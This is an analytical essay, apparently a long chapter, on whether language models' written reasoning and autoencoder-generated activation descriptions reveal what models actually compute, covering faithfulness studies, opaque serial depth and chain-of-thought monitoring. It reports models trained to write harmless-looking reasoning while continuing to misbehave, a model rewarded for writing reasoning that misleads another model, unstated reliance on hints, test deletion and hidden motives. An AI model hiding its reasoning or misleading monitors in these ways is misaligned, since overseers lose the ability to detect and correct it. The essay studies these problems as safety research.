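Every word in a chain of thought depends on the activations of the model that wrote it, with no person's beliefs in between, as with the output of Walton's description machine. But when a model writes "I chose C because the dates match", the sentence may also reflect expectations about how people justify their answers, which the model learned from human writing, much as a painting can reflect the painter's expectations.

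Turpin's team in effect tested for natural dependence by putting every correct answer under the same letter. The pattern changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention it, and few people would give it as a reason either. Zaman and Srivastava's models almost never mentioned black squares, but they were somewhat more likely to mention a professor's opinion, which people do cite as a reason. The stated reasons thus seem to depend partly on what people would accept as a reason, and not only on what caused the answer.

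Chains of thought that give reasons also do poorly on the similarity condition. Angdembay and colleagues describe an algebra problem that Llama 3.1 8B got wrong on its own, answering E. When given a hint that the answer was B, it wrote a coherent derivation of B and never mentioned the hint. A reader could easily confuse this text with one from a model that had solved the problem, although the two would have very different causes. Such a chain of thought therefore has most in common with a witness's written statement, which meets neither of Walton's conditions. A witness can still be truthful, but we need grounds for believing them.

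The comparison fits less well when a model writes out sums and then uses them, because the writing is part of how it computes the answer and not only a report of it.

Training a model on its readers' approval would make its written reasoning a less reliable guide to what caused its answer. People like tidy arguments and may prefer a justification written afterward to the original reasoning, as they did in the study by Palod and colleagues. If a company trained models to satisfy such preferences, two models that reached an answer in different ways could learn to write the same appealing account. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment with a similar result, in which researchers rewarded models for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor. The models learned to write harmless-looking text but continued to misbehave.

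Hase and Potts's simulator also reads the reasoning, but the reward depends on whether its prediction matches what the model does, not on whether it rates the reasoning highly.

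## Whether reasoning the model needs is reasoning we can read

When a model writes out a sum and then uses the result, the text is one of the causes of its answer. Hint experiments instead test whether the text reports the causes. If a model can't reach an answer without writing something down, we might expect the text to show how it got there.

### Why models write things down

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, a transformer passes activations through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can do many calculations in parallel, but it needs the output of the layer below, so the model can do only a limited number of calculations in sequence for each token.

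Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and gives a model a long list of swaps. Following the ball one swap at a time soon takes more steps than the model has layers. Combining the swaps in pairs, then combining those pairs, and so on takes fewer steps, but the number still grows with the list. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) includes combining such rearrangements among the problems that transformers can't solve in general if they have to answer at once. That limit depends on a widely believed conjecture about circuits.

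A model can get around the limit by writing down intermediate results. Inside the network, information moves only up through the layers and forward to later tokens, so a result from the last layer can't return to the first. But each token the model writes becomes an input to the first layer. A model that writes "third cup" after a swap therefore only has to work out the next swap before it writes again.

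*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes parts of transformers, called iteration heads, that carry results forward in this way. In a counting task, for example, one such head picks up "Step 4" from the text so that the model can write "Step 5". The paper also reports a comparison across 20 benchmarks in which written reasoning helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic logic.

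### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure how many successive steps a model can take without writing anything readable. They treat a network as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding two numbers or taking the larger of two. A circuit's depth is the number of operations on the longest path from an input to an output. The depth of a network that computes the function *f* is the depth of the shallowest circuit *C* that computes the same function:

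Depth(*f*) = min over *C* of (max over paths *P* in *C* of Length(*P*)).

They consider only circuits of reasonable size, because a gigantic lookup table could otherwise make a network seem misleadingly shallow. They then mark some points in the computation as interpretable, usually the prompt and every token the model writes. The *opaque serial depth* is the greatest depth between one interpretable point and the next.

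Both toy networks have an opaque serial depth of 2. One circuit takes the smaller of *a* and *b*, then the larger of that result and *c*. Another takes the larger of *a* and *c* and the larger of *b* and *c*, then the smaller of those two results. The depths must match because the networks compute the same function, and the definition depends only on the function. Opaque serial depth therefore measures how much unwritten reasoning a network can do, but can't show which algorithm it runs.

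Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated circuit depths for Google's Gemma 3 models, from 4,490 for the version with 1 billion weights to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. These are upper bounds, since finding the shallowest circuit for a network that large is probably impractical. Adding up a thousand numbers already takes a depth of 10, and the layers do a great deal of such adding, so a depth of 11,662 doesn't mean that the largest model can reason through 11,662 steps. To know which problems a model would have to write out, we would also need to know how much depth the problems require, which is usually very hard to establish.

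The measure is more useful for comparing designs:

| Design | What opaque serial depth grows with |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | The number of layers and, slowly, the length of the text |
| Recurrent network | The number of layers plus the number of tokens |
| Transformer that feeds its activations back in instead of writing tokens | The number of layers times the number of unwritten steps |
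| Model with an unreadable memory that lasts between queries | No limit |

### The argument that hard tasks force reasoning into the text

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed the measure to make precise an argument from Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. With a premise about language that Brown-Cohen and colleagues spell out, it goes roughly like this:

1. Between one token and the next, a transformer can take only a limited number of successive steps.
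2. Some hard tasks need more steps than that.
3. A transformer can carry a result from its last layer back to its first only by writing a token.
4. So a model that solves such a task must put some of its intermediate results into the text.
5. Models learn to write from human text, so their words probably mean roughly what people take them to mean.
6. So people can follow at least part of the reasoning by reading it.

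The first four steps seem fairly secure for standard transformers. The fifth depends on how the model is trained. Training a model to imitate people's writing forces it to use words as people do, but rewarding it only for correct answers lets it use any text that leads to them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think that imitation still has more influence on chains of thought, but that this may change if companies greatly increase reward-based training.

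### Whether models use what they write

An argument about very hard tasks doesn't show what models do on ordinary ones. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how much a model with 175 billion weights relied on its chain of thought. They cut its chains of thought short after each sentence and asked for an answer. The chain of thought changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems.

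They also had another model insert mistakes. In one problem, 30% of people own a TV and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of all the people own at least four. After the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning, the model calculated 6%. That answer wasn't among the options, and the model chose 4.67%, although the question still contained the right figures.

The model's answers could depend on its written reasoning even when writing it barely improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, writing raised accuracy by about one percentage point, but the text affected the answers more than on any other task except algebra. In most cases, larger models relied less on their text, as we would expect if they can do more computation between tokens.

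These tests check whether a model uses its written reasoning, not whether that reasoning is true, and Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that passing doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Failing is also ambiguous, because a model might use its written reasoning even if it could reach the same answer without it.

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, looked for this kind of reliance inside mostly small models. They ran each model on a question with a chain of thought and again without one. At the positions of the chain-of-thought tokens, they then replaced the activations from the first run with activations from the second, and measured how much less likely the correct answer became. As a control, they did the same at random positions elsewhere. If *T* is the drop from replacing the text's activations and *R* is the drop from the random replacements, a layer's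 score is

max(0, *T* − *R*) / (*T* + *R*),

or 0 if both drops are tiny. A score near 0 suggests that, at that layer, the answer doesn't depend especially on the text.

On yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, the average score across layers ranged from 0.123 for the highest-scoring model to 0.000 for Qwen3-4B. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small model that Microsoft trained for reasoning, scored 0.082. The general-purpose phi-4, nearly four times as large, scored 0.0065.

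The low-scoring models may still have used what they wrote. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out that a model could read the text in an early layer and move the information to other positions, where later replacements would miss it. Averaging over layers also gives a low score to a model that relies heavily on its text in only one or two layers. The results table may contain an error, because two different models have identical entries in every column. Still, the models scored higher on arithmetic problems that needed more intermediate calculation, which fits the argument that harder tasks make models rely on their text.

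### Text as stored state

A model could rely on every word it writes even if those words don't explain what it does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that an interpretable point gives only a "snapshot of part of the computational state", not the whole algorithm. They add that a chain of thought can still serve as an explanation, because models often imitate people who set out their reasoning in full. Opaque serial depth doesn't measure whether a chain of thought explains the model's computation in this way.

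Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, take the idea of a snapshot further. They compare a model to someone trying to solve a problem on a whiteboard whose memory resets every 10 seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. They might do several calculations in their head and write only the result, and they might use abbreviations that mean nothing to anyone else. If *S*ₖ is the text after *k* steps and *M*(*S*ₖ) is the token the model adds, then

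*S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ followed by *M*(*S*ₖ).

Nothing else has to survive from one step to the next, because the model can recompute its earlier activations from the text.

Their example is the Catalan numbers, 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. One way to get 42 is to multiply the earlier numbers in pairs and add the results: 14 + 5 + 4 + 5 + 14. A program that works this way needs the earlier numbers, but the list doesn't reveal the method. Another program could produce the same list by multiplying the latest number by (4*n* − 2)/(*n* + 1), which is 3 in the last step, where *n* = 5. A third could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one back. Its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and a reader who didn't know about the added 10 would misread every number.

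Models can learn something like a private code. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) rewarded Qwen3-235B for answering correctly while writing reasoning that misled another model. Qwen learned to state the correct answer early, write a word such as "wait" or "however", and then argue for a wrong conclusion. The other model accepted the wrong conclusion, but Qwen went back to its first answer.

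That required a reward for being misleading, and some evidence suggests that models normally use words with their usual meanings. Lanham and colleagues found that their model did about as well with a reworded chain of thought, which suggests that the phrasing carried little hidden information. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examined the activations of DeepSeek V3 while it solved systems of equations in writing. Each intermediate value appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it. So the model seems to have been using the numbers it wrote, although this doesn't show how it calculated them.

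Readers may still misunderstand how a model uses its text. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, gave 80 people 50 questions about reasoning that DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for school maths problems. For each question, participants saw a target sentence and chose which of four earlier sentences the model had needed in order to write it. To find the right answers, the researchers had deleted earlier sentences one at a time and let the model write the target sentence again. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 50%. When at least half of them agreed on an answer, it was right only 40% of the time.

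One of the questions suggests a more modest reading of this result. A man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." It depends on the sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Deleting an earlier sentence that gives the length makes no difference, presumably because the model can still get the length from the question. Deleting "let me break this down" changes what the model writes next. People who missed this could still have understood why the man runs 540 metres a week. So the study shows that people are bad at predicting which sentence prompts the next one, but not that they misunderstand the calculation.

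### Dots in place of reasoning

A model can benefit even from text that has no relevant meaning. Pfau and colleagues trained a small transformer to say whether any three items in a list of numbers added up to zero, with digits wrapping around at 10. With 12 items, it was right 66% of the time when it had to answer immediately and 100% of the time when a row of dots came before the answer. On a similar task with pairs, dots raised accuracy from 78.7% to 93.6%, and written reasoning raised it to 95.1%.

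Each dot gives the transformer another set of activations. It can add a different pair of numbers at each dot, all at once, and then check whether a third number completes any of the sums. Dots therefore let a model do more calculations in parallel, but not a longer sequence of them. They wouldn't let it follow the ball through an arbitrarily long list of swaps, so this result is compatible with the argument that some tasks require written steps.

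Using dots in this way was hard to learn. The model also had to train on written solutions that split the problem into separate sums. Training on dots alone gave no benefit. Lanham and colleagues had found that dots didn't help their much larger model either.

More recent models can benefit from such *filler tokens* without special training. Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models by inserting the numbers from 1 to 100 before the answer. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 57.0% on multi-step arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication. Several other models gained little or nothing.

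They also told Opus 4.5 to answer "N/A" whenever the product was odd. It did so for 33.5% of the odd products without filler and 44.5% with it, and its accuracy on the other products didn't drop. This check is easy, since a product is odd only if both numbers are odd. Filler didn't clearly help Opus with harder rules. But someone reading the filler, which was the numbers from 1 to 100, couldn't have told that the model was checking anything.

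Baherwani and colleagues call this *invisible reasoning*, meaning computation that affects the output but leaves no interpretable trace in the tokens. The name may not fit every case. In one test on Qwen3-235B, filler tokens helped even when the researchers prevented the activations at those tokens from using information from the question. Those activations can't have been working on the problem, so the benefit must have come from something else, such as a change in how the model distributed its attention.

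Brauer and colleagues have better evidence of real calculation. They gave two large models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, problems such as adding the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, with dots before the answer. They used the *logit lens*, which applies the network's final step to activations from earlier layers to see which words those activations make most likely. The first number usually appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When DeepSeek got the answer wrong, the two numbers usually appeared but the sum did not.

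Their method recovered the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases, with another language model interpreting the results. To test whether the answer depended on the activations at the dots, they copied those activations from one problem into another. With 100 dots, DeepSeek then gave the first problem's answer about 13% of the time. This modest rate suggests that the model also relied on information from elsewhere.

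The model uses the row of dots, but the row is the same for every question, so it doesn't track the calculation. The activations at the dots do track it, and researchers who can inspect them can read parts of the calculation. A model can therefore need extra tokens that reveal nothing to someone reading only the text.

### Reading the text to predict behaviour

Korbak and colleagues, a large group from AI companies, universities and research institutes, nevertheless want developers to preserve *monitorability*, the degree to which a reader can predict or detect properties of a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. They describe the ability to monitor chains of thought as a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety.

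Someone reading a model's reasoning can often stop a bad action without knowing how the network decided on it. If a model fixing a program writes "I can't get this test to pass, so I'll delete it," a reader can stop it from deleting the test without knowing which activations led to the plan or whether the stated reason is the real one.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, from researchers at OpenAI, measures this with a second model that reads the text and looks for some property, such as misbehaviour. The score is

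(share of real cases caught) × (share of other cases correctly cleared).

A monitor can be scored by multiplying the share of misbehaviour it catches by the share of everything else it correctly clears. One that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. Monitoring may be easier on hard tasks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments in which models that needed their chain of thought to do a task well struggled to hide their behaviour from a monitor.

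This seems a good reason to read chains of thought even if they are poor explanations. But a monitor's score depends on what it is looking for. A chain of thought could reliably show that a model plans to delete a test and still be useless for finding out whether the model had recognised a hint.

Written text may not always be the best thing to monitor. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared models that write their reasoning with models that do some of it in activations, and tested how well monitors could detect that a model had relied on a hint. Detection depended more on the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals than on whether the model had written its reasoning down.

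Chains of thought became common because they made models better at hard problems, not because people could read them. If a less readable method works better, developers will have a strong incentive to switch. Training may partly counteract this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) treats the chain of thought as something a model learns to produce for its own task, and examines whether it also serves the monitor's task. Its training method improved predictions of safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks. The method doesn't use feedback from a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool.

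### Models that need to write less

The argument from hard tasks covers fewer tasks as models learn to do more reasoning without writing it out. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is substantially less monitorable than its earlier models and can do many more tasks without any chain of thought. Google DeepMind has said that Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of past models, though still legible and informative. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, draws on 25 expert interviews and other evidence to assess how AI systems in general may become harder to oversee.

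The drop in monitorability that OpenAI reports means that Astra's text contains less incriminating information when the model misbehaves, according to the system card quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*. The text could be as easy to understand as before and still leave out what a monitor needs.

Researchers at OpenAI worry that changes to training methods or data, and even continued scaling, could make chains of thought less monitorable. If scaling has this effect because larger models can do more computation between tokens, developers may not be able to keep models dependent on written reasoning just by changing the rewards used in training. They might also have to give up some of the improvements that make models more capable.

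How much reasoning a model needs to write out also depends on the network's design. According to media reports that OpenAI has not fully confirmed, Astra is a "looped transformer", which can run activations through the same layers several times before writing a token. Each extra pass would add to the opaque serial depth, so a problem that once required several written steps might no longer require any.

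## Descriptions generated from a model's internal states

As models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, people who want to follow it will have to rely more on activations. Researchers have therefore trained language models to describe activations in words. These descriptions read a little like a chain of thought, but they are generated from the activations themselves, so they are a good test of whether text that depends on a model's internals reveals what the model computed.

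### From an activation to words and back

A *natural language autoencoder* is a pair of language models, one that turns an activation into text and one that rebuilds the activation from that text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained such pairs for three of Anthropic's Claude models. Each pair works in four steps:

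1. The model under study processes some text, and a program records its activation *h* at one token, usually about two-thirds of the way up the layers.
2. The *verbalizer*, a copy of the model, receives a fixed prompt in which *h* takes the place of one token. It writes a description *z* of four or five short passages.
3. The *reconstructor*, a second copy that keeps only the layers up to the one that produced *h*, reads *z* and outputs a guess *ĥ*.
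4. The program scores the description by the squared distance ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², where smaller is better.

The reconstructor learns to make closer guesses, and the verbalizer learns to write descriptions that lead to them. The usual measure of success is the *fraction of variance explained*:

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation).

If always guessing the mean gave an error of 0.5 and the pair's error was 0.15, the fraction would be 0.7.

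Untrained copies write nonsense when they receive an activation in place of a word, so training begins with a *warm start*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another Claude model read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses. This typically gave a fraction of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty limited how far the verbalizer drifted from its initial writing style.

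The text can score well without being readable or true. Suppose we built an autoencoder for *h* in the lender's version of Network 1, where *h* is on if the applicant has both a sufficient income and a steady job. The verbalizer writes "The applicant has a guarantor" when *h* is on and "The applicant has no guarantor" when it is off. The reconstructor learns to map the first sentence to 1 and the second to 0. The fraction of variance explained is then a perfect 1, although *h* has nothing to do with guarantors.

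Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so they didn't depend much on exact wording. But the guarantor code would still work after translation because it depends on what the sentences mean, so the test can't rule out descriptions that are consistently false.

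### Editing a rabbit into a mouse

One of their experiments began with a line of verse, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which Claude Opus 4.6 would normally follow with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written that word, the verbalizer's description mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference between the two results, and added a scaled version of it to the model's activation at the line break.

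With strong enough steering, Opus stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat. Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited description didn't change Opus's rhyme, but it worked on the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 at a different layer.

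This is fairly good evidence that the activation was related to the coming rhyme. But the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the push might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus for an odd number while its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and pushed the activation accordingly, it gave odd numbers more often, and a random push had less effect. However, the model's original behaviour depended on small details of the set-up, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

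Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions contain many false claims about the text the model was reading, and that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. They also acknowledge that the verbalizer might infer things the activation doesn't contain, and that nobody can trace which part of the activation led to which words. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so covering more than around ten thousand tokens of a transcript is impractical. Each pair reads a single layer, and its descriptions can't show how a model combines information across layers or which algorithm it runs. For Network 1, the best possible description would be something like "*h* is on", which leaves out what *h* does to the output.

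### Starting from false descriptions

In the summer of 2026, researchers tested how much the finished descriptions depend on Claude's guesses in the warm start. They ran Anthropic's published code on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small and old model, with 20,000 documents instead of Anthropic's 100,000. Otherwise, they changed only the guesses.

They first added to every guess a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed, a view Qwen is unlikely to hold. The verbalizer learned to repeat the sentence, but further training removed it within the first 100 of about 780 rounds. A love of Carthage expressed through the wording also disappeared almost completely. Descriptions could be at most 150 tokens long, so remarks that didn't help the reconstructor wasted space.

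The researchers then told Claude to make every statement about the text false. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century. The researchers trained one autoencoder from these false guesses and another from ordinary ones. Another Claude model judged how many of the autoencoders' statements were plausible, meaning true of the text, for 1,000 texts that neither autoencoder had trained on.

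| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained from Claude's own guesses | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained by the finished pair | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible statements after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible statements after all training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The pair that started from false descriptions reconstructed activations almost as well as the other pair, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. One likely reason is that Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to say only false things. A pair that started from only the final paragraph of each guess, which describes the end of the text, reached 0.67. The false statements may also have varied with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor could learn, like the sentences about guarantors. In a quick follow-up, a verbalizer that first learned to quote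 the last 64 tokens also reached 0.67. It invented passages that often had roughly the right subject or tone.

The experiment covered one small model, and nobody would choose such a start in practice. The 99.3% is also less dramatic by comparison, because more than 92% of the ordinary pair's statements were implausible too. Anthropic's pair for Opus 4.6 did much better. About 64% of its claims about themes were correct, as were 28% of those about named things and 24% of those about details. But it explained only 61% of the variance, less than either of the small pairs. Perhaps the most worrying result is that the ordinary Qwen pair's statements became less plausible as training improved its reconstructions.

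### Walton's machine, with a second half

A verbalizer is close to a real version of Walton's imaginary machine that prints descriptions. It turns an activation into words without anyone's beliefs coming in between, and a different activation will usually lead to different words.

Walton assumed that his machine's descriptions were accurate, but a verbalizer's often aren't. A verbalizer has also learned from human writing, and from Claude's guesses, what descriptions of a model's thoughts usually look like, and it may fill gaps with what it expects, as painters do. Given an activation from a passage about Korean historical records, one verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. A verbalizer therefore does worse than Walton's machine on natural dependence.

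A verbalizer may do better on similarity, because its mistakes tend to be close in meaning, such as naming the wrong chronicle from the right dynasty. The scoring encourages this, because it only slightly penalizes a description that leads to a nearby activation. Some small errors still matter a great deal. A description in which even numbers earn a reward is very similar to one in which they earn a penalty, yet changing one to the other changed which numbers Opus chose.

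Walton's machine also works in only one direction, from scene to printout, so a reader can't change a word in the printout and see how the scene would change. The reconstructor, however, turns an edited description back into an activation that researchers can put into the model.

### Picking out a state and saying what it does

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description picks out the right activation. They imagine a state described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part of the description *identifies* the state, while the second *characterises* what it does.

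If the first part of the description already contains all the information needed for the reconstruction, deleting the second part doesn't lower the score. Replacing the second part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction, whether or not the claim was true.

Šekrst and Geld support this with two ideas from the philosophy of language. Gottlob Frege distinguished what an expression refers to from how it presents it. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first hints at how Claude got from Dallas to Austin. The two phrases would score equally with a reconstructor that needed only Texas. Saul Kripke pointed out that a description can fix what a word refers to without giving its meaning. The length of a certain stick in Paris once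 fixed the length of a metre, but "metre" doesn't mean "the length of that stick". Šekrst and Geld add that a reader's belief about what a state does fails Nozick's sensitivity condition, because a false characterisation could have scored just as well.

The example from Frege doesn't fit perfectly, since both phrases about Texas are true and the main worry is about false descriptions. The comparison with a police line-up is better. A witness may describe a suspect well enough for the police to pick them out, but any account of what the suspect did is a separate claim that nobody has checked.

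The argument shows only that the score gives little reason to believe characterisations, not that they are usually false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some connection between the score and truth. When they deleted single claims from descriptions, removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one. But removing a false claim related to the text also worsened it more than removing an unrelated one, and both patterns were noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that this is expected if the reconstructor responds to closeness rather than truth. The deleted claims were all about the text, so the test didn't cover claims about what the model did with it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) is similarly limited, because it judges whether each claim is true of the activation but not whether it describes the computation that follows.

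*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested how well an autoencoder's own reconstructor could match descriptions to activations and distinguish true descriptions from false ones. The reconstructor ranked the verbalizer's description above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time, which is compatible with guessing given just 35 such comparisons. Denamganaï also had to assume that the original descriptions were true, and tested only claims that could be checked against the conversation. Claims about the model's own processing would presumably be harder to judge.

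Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" changed the verse, so one could object that the words must have mattered. Šekrst and Geld agree that they mattered, but say that the new word only led the reconstructor to a different activation. The researchers learned what that activation does by putting it into the model and reading the verse. This argument seems right, though the example also shows that descriptions can make such experiments much easier to set up.

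### Descriptions as hypotheses

Defenders of the method can accept most of this argument, because they treat the descriptions as hypotheses and don't ask readers to trust them on their own. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a public announcement, describes the method in its subtitle as turning Claude's thoughts into text, but it also advises readers to look for themes instead of relying on single claims, and to confirm findings by other methods.

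Some of these hypotheses have been useful as leads. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. In another test, automated auditors investigated a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The auditors identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an autoencoder, compared with less than 3% without one.

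Šekrst and Geld answer that the checks are missing where people most need them. Researchers can search training data for mismatched translations, but they have no independent record of whether a model is deceiving them or believes it is being tested. Anthropic reports that descriptions showed signs of such a belief on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark and in fewer than 1% of real conversations.

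Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this measure by comparing it between tests and real use, rewriting test prompts to be more realistic, and pushing the model's activations towards or away from the idea of being tested. The measure generally moved in the expected direction. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but say it might represent artificial-sounding prompts or benchmark formats.

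That objection is persuasive for the first two checks but weaker for the third. The researchers calculated the push by comparing a prompt that said the model was being tested with a matched prompt that didn't, so the format of a benchmark can't easily explain the result. Still, the result shows only that the verbalizer can detect the idea of testing when someone adds it to the activations, not that the model believed it was being tested in an ordinary run.

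Šekrst and Geld want researchers to keep using autoencoders, but to list identifying claims separately from characterising ones and publish the error rate for claims that people can check. They would also test a sample of the characterising claims by editing each one and rebuilding the activation, as in the mouse example. If the activation didn't change, the score would give the claim no support. If it did, the researcher could push the model in the new direction and compare its behaviour with what the claim predicts.

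In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether an autoencoder's descriptions reveal what caused a model's mistake. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 questions with a black square beside each correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the square to find out whether it had caused the mistake. A second model then had to judge from the autoencoder's description alone whether the square was the cause. Its success stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 rounds of training, and changes to the method that helped with most other tasks didn't help here. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

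The descriptions did better at revealing what a state contained. Qwen could identify the native language of an essay's writer more accurately from descriptions of its activations than from the essay itself. A little extra training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones also made the descriptions more accurate, but longer training made them vague. On some tasks, performance fell while the reconstructions were still improving.

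### Asking a model why it chose an answer

It would be much easier to ask the model itself what caused its answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) examined whether a model's reply to such a question draws on the actual cause. Each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions began with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. This sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 68.3 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 63.8 for Llama-3.2-3B and 65.0 for Qwen3-8B.

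When asked why they had chosen the option, the models rarely credited the expert. Three of the four models tested did so on 1.8% of questions or fewer, and Qwen3-8B did so on 6.4%. Llama-3.2-1B followed the expert much less often than the other three models.

A model could use the expert's opinion to write its explanation without mentioning it, so reading the explanation can't show whether it did. Eftekharizadeh therefore looked for a direction in the activations that predicted which option the expert had named, and found one in Llama-3.2-3B that did so very well (*R*² = 0.95). Erasing this direction from the state at the end of the question moved the probabilities of the explanation's first word 0.28% of the way towards what they would have been if the expert had named a different option. Erasing a random direction with the same general statistical pattern had less effect, which seemed to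 suggest that the explanation used the expert's opinion.

In the next, stricter control, Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels that recorded which option the expert had named, then fitted a new direction by the same procedure. Erasing this direction still reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The result therefore failed a criterion set in advance, which required the scrambled direction to reproduce clearly less than half of the effect.

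Another test had a similar problem. Copying internal states from the answering stage into the explaining stage moved the explanation by 0.194 on the study's scale, while copying states from a run in which the expert had named a different option moved it by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect came from inserting such states, whatever they contained about the expert.

Eftekharizadeh concludes only that these experiments didn't establish that the explanations use the expert's opinion. The explanations might use it through several positions at once or through a non-linear code, neither of which the experiments could detect. The scrambled control was also imperfect, because scrambling changed which pairs of options the procedure compared. Llama-3.2-1B passed one version of the test, but in that version the edits along the real direction were about three to twelve times as large as those along the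 control directions, which could explain why it passed.

An experiment with scrambled labels has also cast doubt on evidence that models can introspect. Earlier work had shown that models could learn to predict labels derived from their own activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* repeated this with a classifier trained on randomly relabelled sentences, so that the labels still depended on the activations but no longer matched what the sentences meant. The models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. They had probably succeeded before by understanding the sentences, without needing to inspect their own states.

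### Training a model to predict experiments on itself

None of the models in Eftekharizadeh's study had been trained to explain their answers accurately. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on a model, then trained a copy of it to predict the results. In one task, the original Qwen3-8B answered questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: B", and the copy had to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. In the other, the researchers replaced some of the original's activations with those from a similar sentence, and the copy had to predict the new output. They also trained a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, to make the same predictions about Qwen.

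| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Exactly right about removing a hint | Exactly right about replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 8.9% | 5.0% |

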